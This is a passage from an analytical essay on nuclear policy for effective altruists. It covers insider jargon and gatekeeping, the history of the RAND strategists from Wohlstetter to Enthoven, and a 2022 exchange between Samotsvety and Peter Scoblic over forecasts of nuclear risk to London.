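Wiblin would fix a generalist's mistakes by having a veteran correct the draft, which works only if the veteran answers candidly. Lewis warned him that in the nuclear field "people will lie to you". When Wiblin asked about this, Lewis said that a few people are dishonest, but most are performing a ritual about how insiders phrase things.

Someone who says that the United States might "use" nuclear weapons will soon hear that it uses them every day, for deterrence, and that the right word is "employ". Officials do use that word, as in the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). But the correction contains a disputed claim, that the weapons are constantly preventing war. A newcomer who adopts the vocabulary to be polite has accepted that claim without hearing an argument for it. Lewis noticed effective altruists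 writing "de-proliferation" and "anti-proliferation", and predicted that they would get a tedious lecture on why the word is "nonproliferation".

Lewis compared the custom to hazing. People spend years learning the language, come to see those years as their education, and expect the same of everyone else. They needn't be hostile, and Lewis learned the field from many people who hated his views. But the custom still selects people who share the field's ideas and filters out dissent. The habit is hard to break. Lewis caught himself twice during the interview, once using an unexplained abbreviation and once correcting "declassified" to "unclassified".

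### "Launch on warning" and "launch under attack"

Lewis's other example is about what an American president might do on hearing that missiles are on the way. Someone who says that the United States has a "launch on warning" policy will be told that it has a "launch under attack" policy instead. A listener would naturally conclude that American missiles would stay in their silos until enemy warheads had begun to explode.

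That conclusion is unreliable. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified documents, reports that during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as launching after sensors detect an attack and before the first warhead arrives. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, describes the policy the same way and calculates that the president would have at most two or three minutes to decide.

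"Launch under attack" also had a narrower meaning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the policy, found that Strategic Air Command used the term for launches by commanders who held authority in advance but had to wait for confirmation of an attack. Russian military experts have commonly taken it to mean a response to warheads that have already exploded, so the term could mislead adversaries as well as non-specialists.

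The distinction hides the fact that the United States can launch on the evidence of sensors alone. Its 2022 nuclear policy review says that the country keeps this ability but doesn't rely on it. This position is about forty years old. According to the National Security Archive, a directive from President Reagan said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners very unsure how it would respond. Some of the vagueness is therefore deliberate. Officials meant it for Moscow, but it confuses outsiders too.

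The correction also makes an ordinary worry look naive, even though senior insiders have shared it. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House security staff, argued for cancelling the option to launch on warning because the warning systems were not good enough and the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought that using it in an intense crisis would be "inexcusably dangerous". George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the practice as candidates or presidents, but neither changed it.

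A 2023 exchange in the online defence magazine *War on the Rocks* shows how such corrections affect a real debate. In *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp, nuclear researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that "launch on warning" was the better name and that presidents should wait for a confirmed detonation. In their simulations of Russian attacks on the 400 American silo missiles, about 100 to 200 missiles survived even when every Russian weapon worked perfectly. That is at or above the top of the range Luisa Rodriguez had used.

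Adam Lowther, of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, and Derek Williams, an air force officer, replied in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks. They pointed out that the findings came from Montoya's undergraduate thesis, objected that she and Kemp had confused a "posture", a "doctrine" and an "option", and mentioned classified documents that describe the American posture in detail. Yet they treated "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" as interchangeable, which insiders correct newcomers for doing.

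Their reply also contained a real argument. If the United States took its missiles off alert, Russia could fire, check by satellite which silos had survived, and fire again, so it would need fewer warheads for the first wave. A newcomer could easily overlook this. But Montoya and Kemp had asked only that the president wait for a detonation, and missiles on alert could still be launched between the two waves. Lowther and Williams assumed that the United States could convincingly give up the option of launching before a detonation only by taking the missiles off alert. The two sides disagree about that assumption, but a reader has to get past a dispute about the word "posture" to find it.

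### Secrecy, and a year among the insiders

Lewis thinks that gatekeeping is worse in the nuclear field than elsewhere because so much is secret. Some facts are available only to people with a security clearance or people who hear them without authorization, and the second group can't tell whether what they hear is true. During the interview Lewis read out the phases of a declassified American war plan, the last of which is "Dominate". Wiblin asked how the United States would dominate Russia in a nuclear war, but that part was still secret. Even the National Security Archive has been unable to find a study that Blair wrote for Congress's technology office, because the Pentagon classified it so highly.

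The public does get some official information. *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (Mount and Kristensen, 2024) explains that the 2024 report on employment strategy summarises classified guidance. In July 2026 Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a research group, posted an American military instruction on early warning. Hayes (2026) summarises its procedures for avoiding and managing errors, which would help a forecaster estimate the risk of a false alarm. But because of secrecy, inside knowledge still takes many years to acquire, and people who have acquired it have a lot to lose by dissenting.

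The best-known account of this apprenticeship is by an outsider, Carol Cohn. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes a summer workshop on nuclear strategy for 48 college teachers, ten of them women, and the year she then spent at a university centre among the civilians who devise that strategy for the United States. She attended lectures, interviewed students and learned the strategists' language. She liked many of the men and wanted to know how decent people could discuss nuclear war so calmly.

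Cohn suspected that jargon served to exclude people, so she tested this by asking well-informed questions in plain English. The men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to terms like "escalation dominance", they gave her long, detailed answers. This was one woman's experience at one centre, and she didn't count the conversations. Her sex may explain some of the condescension, but it can't explain why the men became more forthcoming when she changed her vocabulary. She was also learning more about the subject as the year went on, which may explain part of the change.

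Making herself understood had drawbacks. She found that she couldn't say "peace" without sounding like an activist, and the nearest respectable term, "strategic stability", refers to the balance of weapons. The more she talked this way, the less frightened of nuclear war she became, and she could go for days without thinking about the people it would kill. She quotes an analysis in which a country that strikes first "ends up worse off" than its victim because it uses two missiles to destroy each one of the enemy's, a conclusion that makes sense only if one counts missiles and ignores the dead.

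Cohn also gives a good example of secrecy. An analyst who had seen the target list for at least two decades told her that the air force "doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories", since an army needs boots. The list was classified, so she couldn't tell whether he meant it literally.

Lewis recommends Cohn's work partly because she noticed things that insiders had stopped seeing. When he read that men in the field like to pat the bombs, he at first denied it, then realised that he did it too. This supports bringing in outsiders, but Cohn's criticism of the field is awkward for outsiders who bring numbers. She blamed the field's detachment on abstract models, which she says mathematicians and economists largely invented. The field judged these models by their internal logic instead of by what happens in the world. Rodriguez's study of surviving warheads uses the same kind of arithmetic,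 although her later work also estimates deaths.

### What the gate keeps out

Wiblin suggested to Lewis that gatekeeping might be useful because, although it may hold back good ideas, it also holds back bad ones, and some caution seems wise with nuclear weapons. This is reasonable if the gatekeepers judge ideas by their quality. In Cohn's account, though, they responded to fluency in the field's jargon, so a dangerous idea expressed in that jargon would have had little trouble getting past them.

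Lewis thinks this has happened. The Bush and Obama administrations believed that keeping an arsenal four or five times the size of China's would "dissuade" China from building more weapons. "Dissuade" was the approved term. Lewis, who had spent years talking to Chinese nuclear specialists, argued that the policy would provoke China instead. He lost that argument, and China is now building up its forces. Lewis has an interest in having been right, and the build-up doesn't prove that American restraint would have prevented it. But it does show that an idea can fail even with the backing of two administrations and the proper vocabulary.

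Newcomers allowed into the field would still lack specialist knowledge. Wiblin proposed cutting each side's deployed arsenal to about 300 warheads, but he misremembered the limit in the New START treaty, which was then in force, as 750. Lewis told him that the limit was 1,550, and that the real number was nearer 1,700 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Lewis still basically agreed with the proposal, but Wiblin needed him to confirm that the mistake did not undermine it.

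The weakest part of the case for generalists is that they had produced little nuclear policy by 2022. That year Lewis told 80,000 Hours that he had not seen many recommendations specific to effective altruism, and that he knew of no bet on nuclear policy that its way of thinking would change. He doubted that there was a nuclear equivalent of the mosquito net, and Wiblin agreed. Wiblin defended generalists by saying that they had been trying to work out how bad the danger was, an easier question than what to do about it. They did give advice on careers and donations, including advice to put other problems first. But 80,000 Hours has concentrated on AI since 2025, so it is now less likely to produce new nuclear proposals.

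When Wiblin asked Lewis what he would change, Lewis made three proposals. The president should promise never to use a nuclear weapon where a conventional one would work as well, the United States should ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, and it should accept limits on missile defence so that Russia and China might limit their missiles. Lewis didn't estimate how much any of these would lower the risk of war, which a generalist would have to ask about when deciding which to fund.

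## An earlier group of outsiders with numbers: the RAND strategists

Generalists were applying quantitative analysis to nuclear planning decades before effective altruists did. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation employed economists, mathematicians, engineers and a few political scientists to advise the air force on nuclear war. Most had little or no military background. Henry Rowen, who worked on RAND's best-known study, said in a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he had degrees in industrial engineering from MIT and economics from Oxford.

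The RAND strategists' main tool was systems analysis, which compares entire approaches to a job by what each would cost and achieve. According to *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li 2018), a history thesis on one of the strategists, they used real data where they had it and hypothetical data where they didn't. In 1961 Robert McNamara became secretary of defense and hired many of them, so people who had been writing reports for the air force were soon helping to decide what it could buy.

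This history supports the third reading of the nuclear record, in which the RAND strategists are a precedent for effective altruism and largely a warning to it. According to Li, the journalist Fred Kaplan (1983) judged in *The Wizards of Armageddon* that they were at best theorists, who relied too much on quantitative analysis with too little data. Scientists in the Second World War had an easier task because they had real attacks to study, while the RAND strategists had no nuclear war to study. According to American Heritage, the scientists who advised on the air campaign against German submarines studied past attacks in detail and then predicted what a new radar or a different altitude would change. They could check their predictions against the next attacks.

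### The bomber bases

RAND's most famous success began in the summer of 1951, when the air force's Air Staff asked how well American bombers could strike after an atomic attack. RAND sped up the work in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force's chief of staff, finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed it widely. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), followed in April 1954 and examined where to base the bombing force of 1956 to 1961. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, was a mathematical logician by training.

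Most of that force would be medium bombers called B-47s, which could attack targets up to 1,750 nautical miles from base without refuelling. The Soviet industrial heartland was 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from the bases in the United States. The air force had planned to keep most of the bombers at home in peacetime and move them to about 70 overseas bases once war began. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, noted that bombers based overseas might be able to attack at over 2.5 times the rate they could manage from home.

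Wohlstetter and colleagues examined the distances from each base to its targets, the best places to enter Soviet air defences, its supplies, and the Soviet bases that could attack it. A base close to its targets saves fuel but is also close to the enemy's bombers. They therefore compared the cost of destroying the same set of Soviet targets with each of four complete systems, including the bombers each would lose on the ground.

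| Base system | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Bombers on advanced overseas bases | Cheap flights, but very vulnerable |
| Bombers on overseas bases further back | Expensive flights, and still vulnerable |
| Bombers in the United States, refuelling in the air | Much safer, but very expensive |
| Bombers in the United States, refuelling on the ground overseas | Much safer, and the cheapest overall |

Refuelling in the air was expensive because long flights needed several tankers for each bomber. Reaching 5,200 miles cost ten times as much as reaching 1,750. An air-refuelled force that could destroy 80 percent of a set of industrial targets would cost more than three times as much as one that landed overseas for fuel.

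Bombers at overseas bases had too little warning to escape, and five-sixths of those bases were within 100 miles of the sea. Even among bombers based at home, Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a Soviet attack using 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers, but less than 20 percent if they had enough warning to evacuate.

Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases to refuel them, so that a plane would spend only two or three hours at a base near Soviet territory. Their advice is often described differently. *The indelicate balance of nuclear modernization* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes RAND's analysts as urging the air force to disperse and defend its overseas bombers. The analysts did find uses for both measures, but keeping the bombers away from the overseas bases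 was safer, because the Soviet Union could use more bombs against more bases and bigger bombs against stronger shelters.

The study's best feature is how it handles ignorance. It admitted that there was "no reliable knowledge" of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956, so it tried one case in which the Soviet Union used 30 bombs against the bombers and another in which it used 120. The larger attack made the advanced overseas bases as expensive as refuelling in the air but hardly affected the system the study preferred, so the choice of system didn't depend on which case was right.

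They also had plenty of help from insiders, which bean later advised effective altruists to seek. Wohlstetter thanked officers on the Air Staff and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers. A separate RAND team confirmed the findings about bases in the United States.

The study's influence is harder to establish. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarising Kaplan, calls RAND's warnings about vulnerable bombers "instrumental" in shaping nuclear strategy and the American arsenal. But Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the air force was already moving towards the system they preferred. It planned to use overseas bases roughly as they proposed for its heavy bombers, and had recently adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium ones. RAND had briefed officers before the full report appeared, so it may have caused some of this shift, but the air force was also responding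 to the growing Soviet stockpile.

The specific advice was also soon outdated. In February 1954, two months before the full report, Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that every defence planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a missile that arrived with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the decade, and began to work out other ways to protect the force.

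### Kaufmann's plan to spare cities

William Kaufmann, a political scientist who learned systems analysis from RAND's economists, started instead with the question of whether an enemy would believe an American threat. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration was relying on "massive retaliation", the threat to answer even a limited attack with far greater force, including nuclear weapons. Kaufmann objected that for the threat to work, an enemy had to believe that the United States could carry it out, that the damage would outweigh any gain, and that the United States would actually do it. Li recounts that Kaufmann thought American restraint in Korea had made the last of these hard to believe.

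SAC's plan for a major war was to use everything it had. Kaufmann considered this suicidal, because Soviet forces would respond by destroying American cities. He and other analysts proposed attacking Soviet military forces first and leaving the cities alone, in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. Jeffrey Lewis, whose doctoral supervisor had studied under Kaufmann, called this "pure speculation" and told 80,000 Hours that nobody knew whether the idea had even occurred to the Soviets.

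According to Lewis, SAC resisted the proposal until its officers realised it could help them argue for more and better weapons. A list of military targets can keep growing after planners run out of large cities. *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg 2026), a Cold War paper reposted this year, includes airbases, harbours, radars, satellite facilities and concentrations of troops, as well as missiles in silos. Each new Soviet silo gave American planners another target. If the Soviet Union strengthened its silos enough, existing American missiles might not be able to destroy them, which was an argument for buying better missiles.

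Counterforce also helped the air force compete with the navy. The navy's first submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit much besides cities, so SAC could argue that its own weapons were the ones that suited the new strategy. According to Lewis, naval officers had condemned attacks on cities until they acquired these missiles, then argued that being able to destroy cities was enough. They adopted counterforce once their missiles became accurate.

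But SAC didn't get the idea of attacking Soviet forces from Kaufmann. In a February 1954 speech quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Nathan Twining, then the air force's chief of staff, said the United States could now aim "to disarm an enemy rather than to destroy him". Before Kennedy took office, General Thomas Power of SAC was using Soviet targets to argue for a new bomber, the B-70, according to George Rathjens, who served on a committee that reviewed strategic weapons for Eisenhower (WGBH, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986*, 1986).

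Kaufmann proposed attacking military forces, which the air force already wanted to do, and showing restraint towards cities, which it didn't want. SAC could accept the attacks and do little about the restraint, since a factory or the Kremlin also counted as a military target. Kaufmann mainly wanted to save cities, but his argument ended up justifying more weapons.

### Enthoven's curve

McNamara and his staff now needed a reason to stop buying missiles. Alain Enthoven, another economist from RAND, supplied one by asking how many weapons would be enough. He considered how much damage each additional one-megaton bomb would do if the bombs were dropped on the Soviet Union one at a time, always on the target that would add the most damage. Each bomb would have at least 60 times the power of the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

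In December 1964 McNamara gave President Johnson the results in the US Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. The first three columns below are his figures, which assume a Soviet population of 240 million with few fallout shelters. The last column is the added deaths divided by the added warheads.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead |
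|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 80% | 22,500 |

The curve flattens because the attacker runs out of large cities. The 50 largest Soviet cities contained about half of the country's industry, and the next 150 contained only another fifth. Beyond about 850 warheads, the remaining targets were towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

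But deaths level off more slowly than industrial damage. Going from 400 warheads to 800 destroys only another three percent of industry but kills another 26 million people. McNamara described the added deaths as an increase of "only about ten percentage points". The bend near 400 therefore comes mostly from industrial damage, and someone who looked only at deaths would have no clear reason to stop there.

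The curve also could not show how much damage would deter the Soviet leadership. McNamara used the term "assured destruction" for the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a surprise attack on American forces. He admitted that the amount of destruction required "cannot be answered precisely", then suggested 55 million deaths and the loss of more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. According to the table, slightly fewer than 300 warheads would do that much damage.

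The standard also kept changing. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Gordon (1963) cited a Pentagon requirement of 68 million deaths and the destruction of half of Soviet industry. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later put the standard at 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry, in a book quoted in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. They called it a "judgment" by the secretary of defense that the president and Congress had accepted. They also expected 100 warheads to kill about 37 million people, 50 percent more than in McNamara's table.

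### Whether the cap worked

Assured destruction helped people argue against new weapons. Gordon used it to question whether the United States needed more than 950 silo-based Minuteman missiles. McNamara used it against a new bomber that would have cost about $9 billion to $11.5 billion. He calculated that the missiles already authorised could kill 105 million people after a Soviet first strike, and that bombers would add only 10 to 15 million deaths and destroy another one or two percent of industry.

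Yet the number of missiles depended less on the analysis than it appeared to. The Office of the Historian has published an internal critique of the Pentagon's missile plans from 1963. In 1961 the Pentagon justified the missiles mainly by their ability to attack Soviet forces. It emphasised limiting damage to the United States in 1962 and assured destruction in 1963. Over those three years it proposed totals of 1,987, 2,163 and 1,972 missiles, while its count of the most urgent Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750.

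The critique argued for 950 Minuteman missiles instead of the planned 1,200. The critic wondered whether McNamara had chosen the smallest number the armed services would accept, and expected Enthoven to respond by changing the rationale for the Pentagon's figures "without changing the figures". If the critic was right, McNamara's staff, like the generals, were fitting analysis to a number they already had. They may have done so because a compromise with the generals was easier to defend when it looked like a calculation.

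The same critique shows how a worst case can inflate a requirement. To justify the larger force, the Pentagon had assumed that six things would all go badly, including Soviet defences, Soviet missile accuracy and American reliability. Even if each had a 50% chance of going badly, the chance of all six doing so was 1 in 64, assuming they were independent. The chance would be higher if one mistake in American intelligence could explain several of them, but the Pentagon would still have needed to say how much it was willing to pay to insure against the worst case.

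The Minuteman force stopped at 1,000, between the critic's number and the Pentagon's. But the cap applied to missiles, not warheads. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* sets out a plan to keep 1,000 Minutemen but give 400 of them several warheads each, and to put a new missile with multiple warheads on submarines. In his public speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that more than 2,200 weapons were on alert, averaging over a megaton each. That was more than five times the 400 at which Enthoven's curve levelled off.

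### How "assured destruction" became MAD

People who wanted more weapons disliked assured destruction because it offered no way to win. Lewis says that Donald Brennan, Herman Kahn and others added the word "mutual" to make the idea sound like suicide. Kahn had worked at RAND, so this was partly a quarrel among former colleagues. The resulting acronym, MAD, helped the critics' case. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, an article from American Foreign Relations, says that people have "unfairly ascribed" the acronym to McNamara.

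Lewis goes further and says there is "no such thing" as mutual assured destruction, meaning that the United States never adopted a policy of accepting that each side could destroy the other. Enthoven's curve was a thought experiment about how many weapons to buy, not a plan for using them. McNamara told Johnson that firing the whole force at cities would be a poor way to protect Americans if deterrence failed. Later presidents moved further from the idea. Carter had a "countervailing strategy", and Reagan signed guidance calling for the United States to "prevail" in a long nuclear war.

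Rob Wiblin objected that the condition exists whatever the policy is called. The United States and Russia were on opposite sides in Ukraine, both knew that either could destroy the other, and he thought this surely made them more careful. Lewis replied that this was just deterrence, and that "mutual" should mean accepting the other side's ability to deter you.

The evidence from Moscow supports Wiblin's point. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) reports that a Soviet defence ministry study in 1968 found no way to win a nuclear war, even by striking first. In 1972 Soviet leaders were told that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry, close to the figures in McNamara's table. According to the former officials, the high command believed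 it had to avoid nuclear war at "all costs".

McNamara also came closer to accepting vulnerability than Lewis suggests. He told Johnson that the Soviet Union could cancel out new American defences for less than they cost to build, so no programme could reliably save more than 80 percent of the population. According to American Foreign Relations, he then tried to persuade leaders in both countries that each side's safety depended on the other's ability to retaliate.

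Still, Lewis has a good reason to insist on the difference between the condition and the plan. He thinks presidents privately regard the war plans as madness but leave them in place because they assume they will never carry them out. In a crisis, those plans might be the only ones ready. He described a war game in which Russia fires one nuclear weapon. Deputy officials who played it chose to win the war by conventional means. Their bosses felt that American credibility required a nuclear reply but were afraid to hit Russia, so they eventually bombed Belarus, which was not involved in the fighting.

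### What effective altruists can learn from RAND

An institution may accept only the part of an analysis that it can use, as SAC did with counterforce. A later episode suggests that the habit lasted. According to *US Nukes 4*, a blog's account of an official video history, war planners set such high damage requirements for each target that they concluded they had too few warheads. General Lee Butler, SAC's last commander, decided that "something was quite wrong". Reforms between 1985 and 1988 brought the plans closer to what presidents had asked for.

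Effective altruists could see their own work used this way. They might reasonably estimate that an attack on military forces would kill fewer people than an attack on cities. Someone who wants more accurate missiles could quote that estimate and leave out the probability of escalation. Effective altruists are less exposed to this than RAND was, since the air force paid for much of RAND's work, but they still can't control who quotes them.

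The strategists often stated their guesses openly, which complicates the worry that precise models hid them. In his memorandum, McNamara discussed uncertainty about technology, how weapons would perform in a real war, and what the enemy would do, and wrote that "no mechanical rule can substitute" for judgement about them. Li defends Kaufmann on similar grounds. In 1956, before he came to rely on such calculations, Kaufmann warned that attitudes based on prewar estimates could change very quickly once fighting started. He never believed that the United States should fight a nuclear war, and preferred to spend money on conventional forces.

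The number 400 is easier to remember than the admission that nobody knew how much destruction would deter Moscow, so these caveats are easily lost when somebody repeats the number without the document. The civilians' manner may not have encouraged officers to ask about them, either. In WGBH's *Interview with Russell Dougherty, 1986* (1986), Dougherty, a general who later commanded SAC, recalls that many in the military thought McNamara's people were markedly arrogant.

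The basing study was more reliable than Kaufmann's plan to spare cities because its main conclusions rested on things analysts could measure or vary, such as distances, fuel costs and the size of an attack. Kaufmann's plan depended on whether Soviet leaders would show restraint in the middle of a nuclear war, which analysts could not determine from calculations about missiles.

Wohlstetter's work is also the basis for the best defence of the RAND strategists, which is that they made it less tempting to fire first. If an enemy can destroy your bombers on the ground, you have to use them quickly or risk losing them. The enemy knows this, so it has a reason to attack even sooner. Leaders whose weapons can survive an attack have time to find out whether a warning is real.

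In the basing study, Wohlstetter and colleagues wanted bombers to leave their bases automatically when radar picked up enough unidentified aircraft, and suggested a trigger sensitive enough to go off two or three times a year. They also wanted the air force to keep this evacuation plan separate from its plan of attack. A false alarm would then waste some fuel and disrupt a night's sleep, but it wouldn't send bombers towards Moscow.

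By 1964 McNamara thought the Soviet Union was highly unlikely to be able to destroy a significant number of American submarines at sea, and he expected many of the missiles in silos to survive an attack. RAND can't take all the credit, since the submarine missiles were a navy programme. Counterforce also worked against the same goal. Leitenberg classes missiles in silos as "time urgent" targets, because an attacker has to hit them before they are launched. As the United States got better at hitting Soviet silos in time, Soviet leaders had more reason to launch early.

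## A forecast of nuclear risk to London, worked through by both sides

In early March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, some effective altruists in London were wondering whether to leave the city. To help answer that question, eight forecasters, five of them from the group Samotsvety, each estimated the chance that a nuclear explosion in London would kill a given resident within the next month. Samotsvety (2022) combined the estimates into a risk of 24 in a million and did not recommend leaving, because of the lost work and hassle.

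Two weeks later, Peter Scoblic replied on the EA Forum with *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (Scoblic, 2022). He had worked on Senate approval of the New START treaty as deputy staff director of the Foreign Relations Committee, and had written a history of American nuclear strategy. He called the group's reasoning questionable and estimated a risk about 15 times as high. He was reluctant to give numbers, but did so to let both sides see where they disagreed. His editor, Josh Rosenberg, who worked with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, called the exchange an adversarial collaboration, meaning joint work by people who disagree but settle together on how to locate or test their disagreement.

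### The two chains

Both forecasts are chains of probabilities. Each step is the chance of an event if the previous one has happened, and multiplying the steps gives the chance of the final event. The last column shows how many times higher Scoblic's figure is.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia fight a conventional war that kills at least 100 troops, within a year | no figure | 5% | |
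| That war turns nuclear | no figure | 25% | |
| A NATO-Russia nuclear exchange kills someone, within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| An informed person fails to leave beforehand | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of people in central London who die | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Chance of death within a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | about 15 |

The forecasters expressed the result in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. They got 24, and Scoblic's chain gives about 370.

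The two sides nearly agreed on the chance of a nuclear war within a year, which the forecasters put at 0.8 percent and Scoblic at 1.25 percent. They disagreed most about whether such a war would reach London, which depends on whether governments can control escalation once someone has used a nuclear weapon. The same disagreement affected whether they thought people could get out in time, which Scoblic doubted partly because he expected the war to spread quickly.

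Scoblic began with the chance of conventional war because he could base that estimate on history. Russia and NATO have confronted each other for decades and mostly avoided direct combat, and a 2018 battle in Syria between American troops and Russian mercenaries did not spread. He judged the chance to be under 10 percent and used the midpoint, 5 percent. For the next step he asked several nuclear specialists, whose answers varied widely, and combined their answers with his own view to get 25 percent. He didn't publish their individual answers, so readers can't compare the specialists' spread with the forecasters'.

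The two sides agreed on 78 percent after they talked privately and found a misunderstanding. Scoblic had first thought the group meant a single "tactical" weapon, which he expected to kill about 8 percent of the people in central London. That figure would have lowered his total to about 38 micromorts, close to the forecasters' 24, so the misunderstanding would have made the two sides seem to agree.

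### Would a nuclear war reach London?

The forecasters thought leaders would have chances to back down at each stage, and that Russia would hesitate to attack a country with its own nuclear weapons. They also doubted that the crisis would "escalate to targeting massive numbers of civilians".

The forecasters' 18 percent implies an 82 percent chance that London would escape even if Russia and NATO were already firing nuclear weapons at each other. Specialists have argued since the early Cold War about whether anyone could stop a war at that point. Scoblic thought the forecasters had taken a very confident position on this without a convincing argument.

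He pointed out that a war plan can avoid targeting civilians and still destroy London. Lewis made the same point about American targets, and Russian doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers", of which London has many. He also thought that Britain would probably answer a strike on London by hitting Moscow, and that Russia would then hit London again with more or larger weapons.

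Scoblic also cited General John Hyten, then the head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2018 that the command's annual exercise ends in global nuclear war every time. This is weak evidence, since an exercise meant to rehearse the whole force may be bound to end that way. Scoblic's stronger point is that in a nuclear crisis, each side has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons on the ground. Wohlstetter hoped to reduce this danger by protecting the bombers.

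But Scoblic also gave a reason for a lower figure. He wrote that if Russia struck Britain while trying to keep the war limited, it might begin with strictly military targets, such as the naval base for Britain's nuclear submarines, and London would survive that stage. The forecasters also argued in their reply that leaders who expect to lose Moscow if they hit London have a strong reason not to hit it. Scoblic thought 50 percent would be reasonable given how little evidence there was, but raised his estimate to 65 percent on his own judgement.

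Scoblic's specialist knowledge was most useful on a smaller matter, the comparison with the Cold War. The forecasters had argued that the risk was lower than it was then, partly because of "new de-escalation methods", and linked to an article about the Washington–Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. Scoblic listed changes that had made the balance less stable, including the collapse of several arms control treaties and the development of new low-yield weapons. The forecasters called this a good overview of reasons for pessimism but wanted reasons for optimism too, such as the renewal of New START. Scoblic considered the renewal the bare minimum, and the treaty has since expired.

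### Two corrections from the forecasters

Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere replied for Samotsvety that two corrections would close the gap. One concerned when people would try to escape London. Scoblic had imagined them leaving after a nuclear war had begun on the Continent, when everyone else would be leaving too. The forecasters meant readers who would leave much earlier, in response to warning signs like those in a list by Rob Wiblin. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a much better chance of escaping, though he wondered how many would follow the list and stay away for months.

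Much of the difference at this step therefore came from two readings of the question. Using the forecasters' 25 percent in Scoblic's calculation lowers his result from 370 micromorts to about 132. Yagudin and Sempere said this brought him within their group's range, but it is slightly above the group's highest forecast of 112.5.

The other correction was about how to average several estimates. In 2019, Luisa Rodriguez had combined three estimates of the yearly probability in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* A study of near misses gave 0.9 percent, a survey of national security experts gave 0.24 percent, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, gave 0.01 percent. Rodriguez took the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, which is 0.38 percent. Yagudin and Sempere preferred the geometric mean of the odds,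 which is 0.13 percent.

Suppose one expert gives an event a 1 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 percent. To get the geometric mean of the odds, one converts the estimates to odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, multiplies them, and takes the square root, which gives odds of about 1 to 30, or 3.2 percent. With three estimates, one takes the cube root.

High estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, while a single very low estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean. If the superforecasters had said 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, Rodriguez's arithmetic mean would have risen only from 0.38 to 0.41 percent, but the geometric mean would have more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.28 percent.

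The better average depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which uses the same pair of 1 and 10 percent, favours the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one expert is correct and you have no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if each expert has part of the evidence, and it has scored somewhat better on hundreds of settled questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. But Metaculus did not accept probabilities below 1 percent, so that result may not apply to risks this small.

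Rodriguez's three sources also measured different things, which neither kind of average can fix. The near-miss study covered only accidental war and gave a range from 0.02 to 7 percent. The superforecasters predicted events before 2021, and Rodriguez had to infer a figure for war between the United States and Russia from the chance they gave of a nuclear attack on Russia.

The correction hardly affects Scoblic's forecast. He mentioned Rodriguez's 0.38 percent as a baseline for the period before the invasion, and said he would raise it to 0.65. But his calculation starts by multiplying 5 percent by 25 percent, and neither number depends on hers. He conceded the point about averages and said it would lower his estimate a bit. Dividing his figure for nuclear war by three, as the forecasters suggested might be right, would put it well below their own. Once the two sides agree about escape, Scoblic's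 risk is still between five and six times theirs. Most of that gap comes from their disagreement about escalation, which neither correction addressed.

### Can anyone put a probability on nuclear war?

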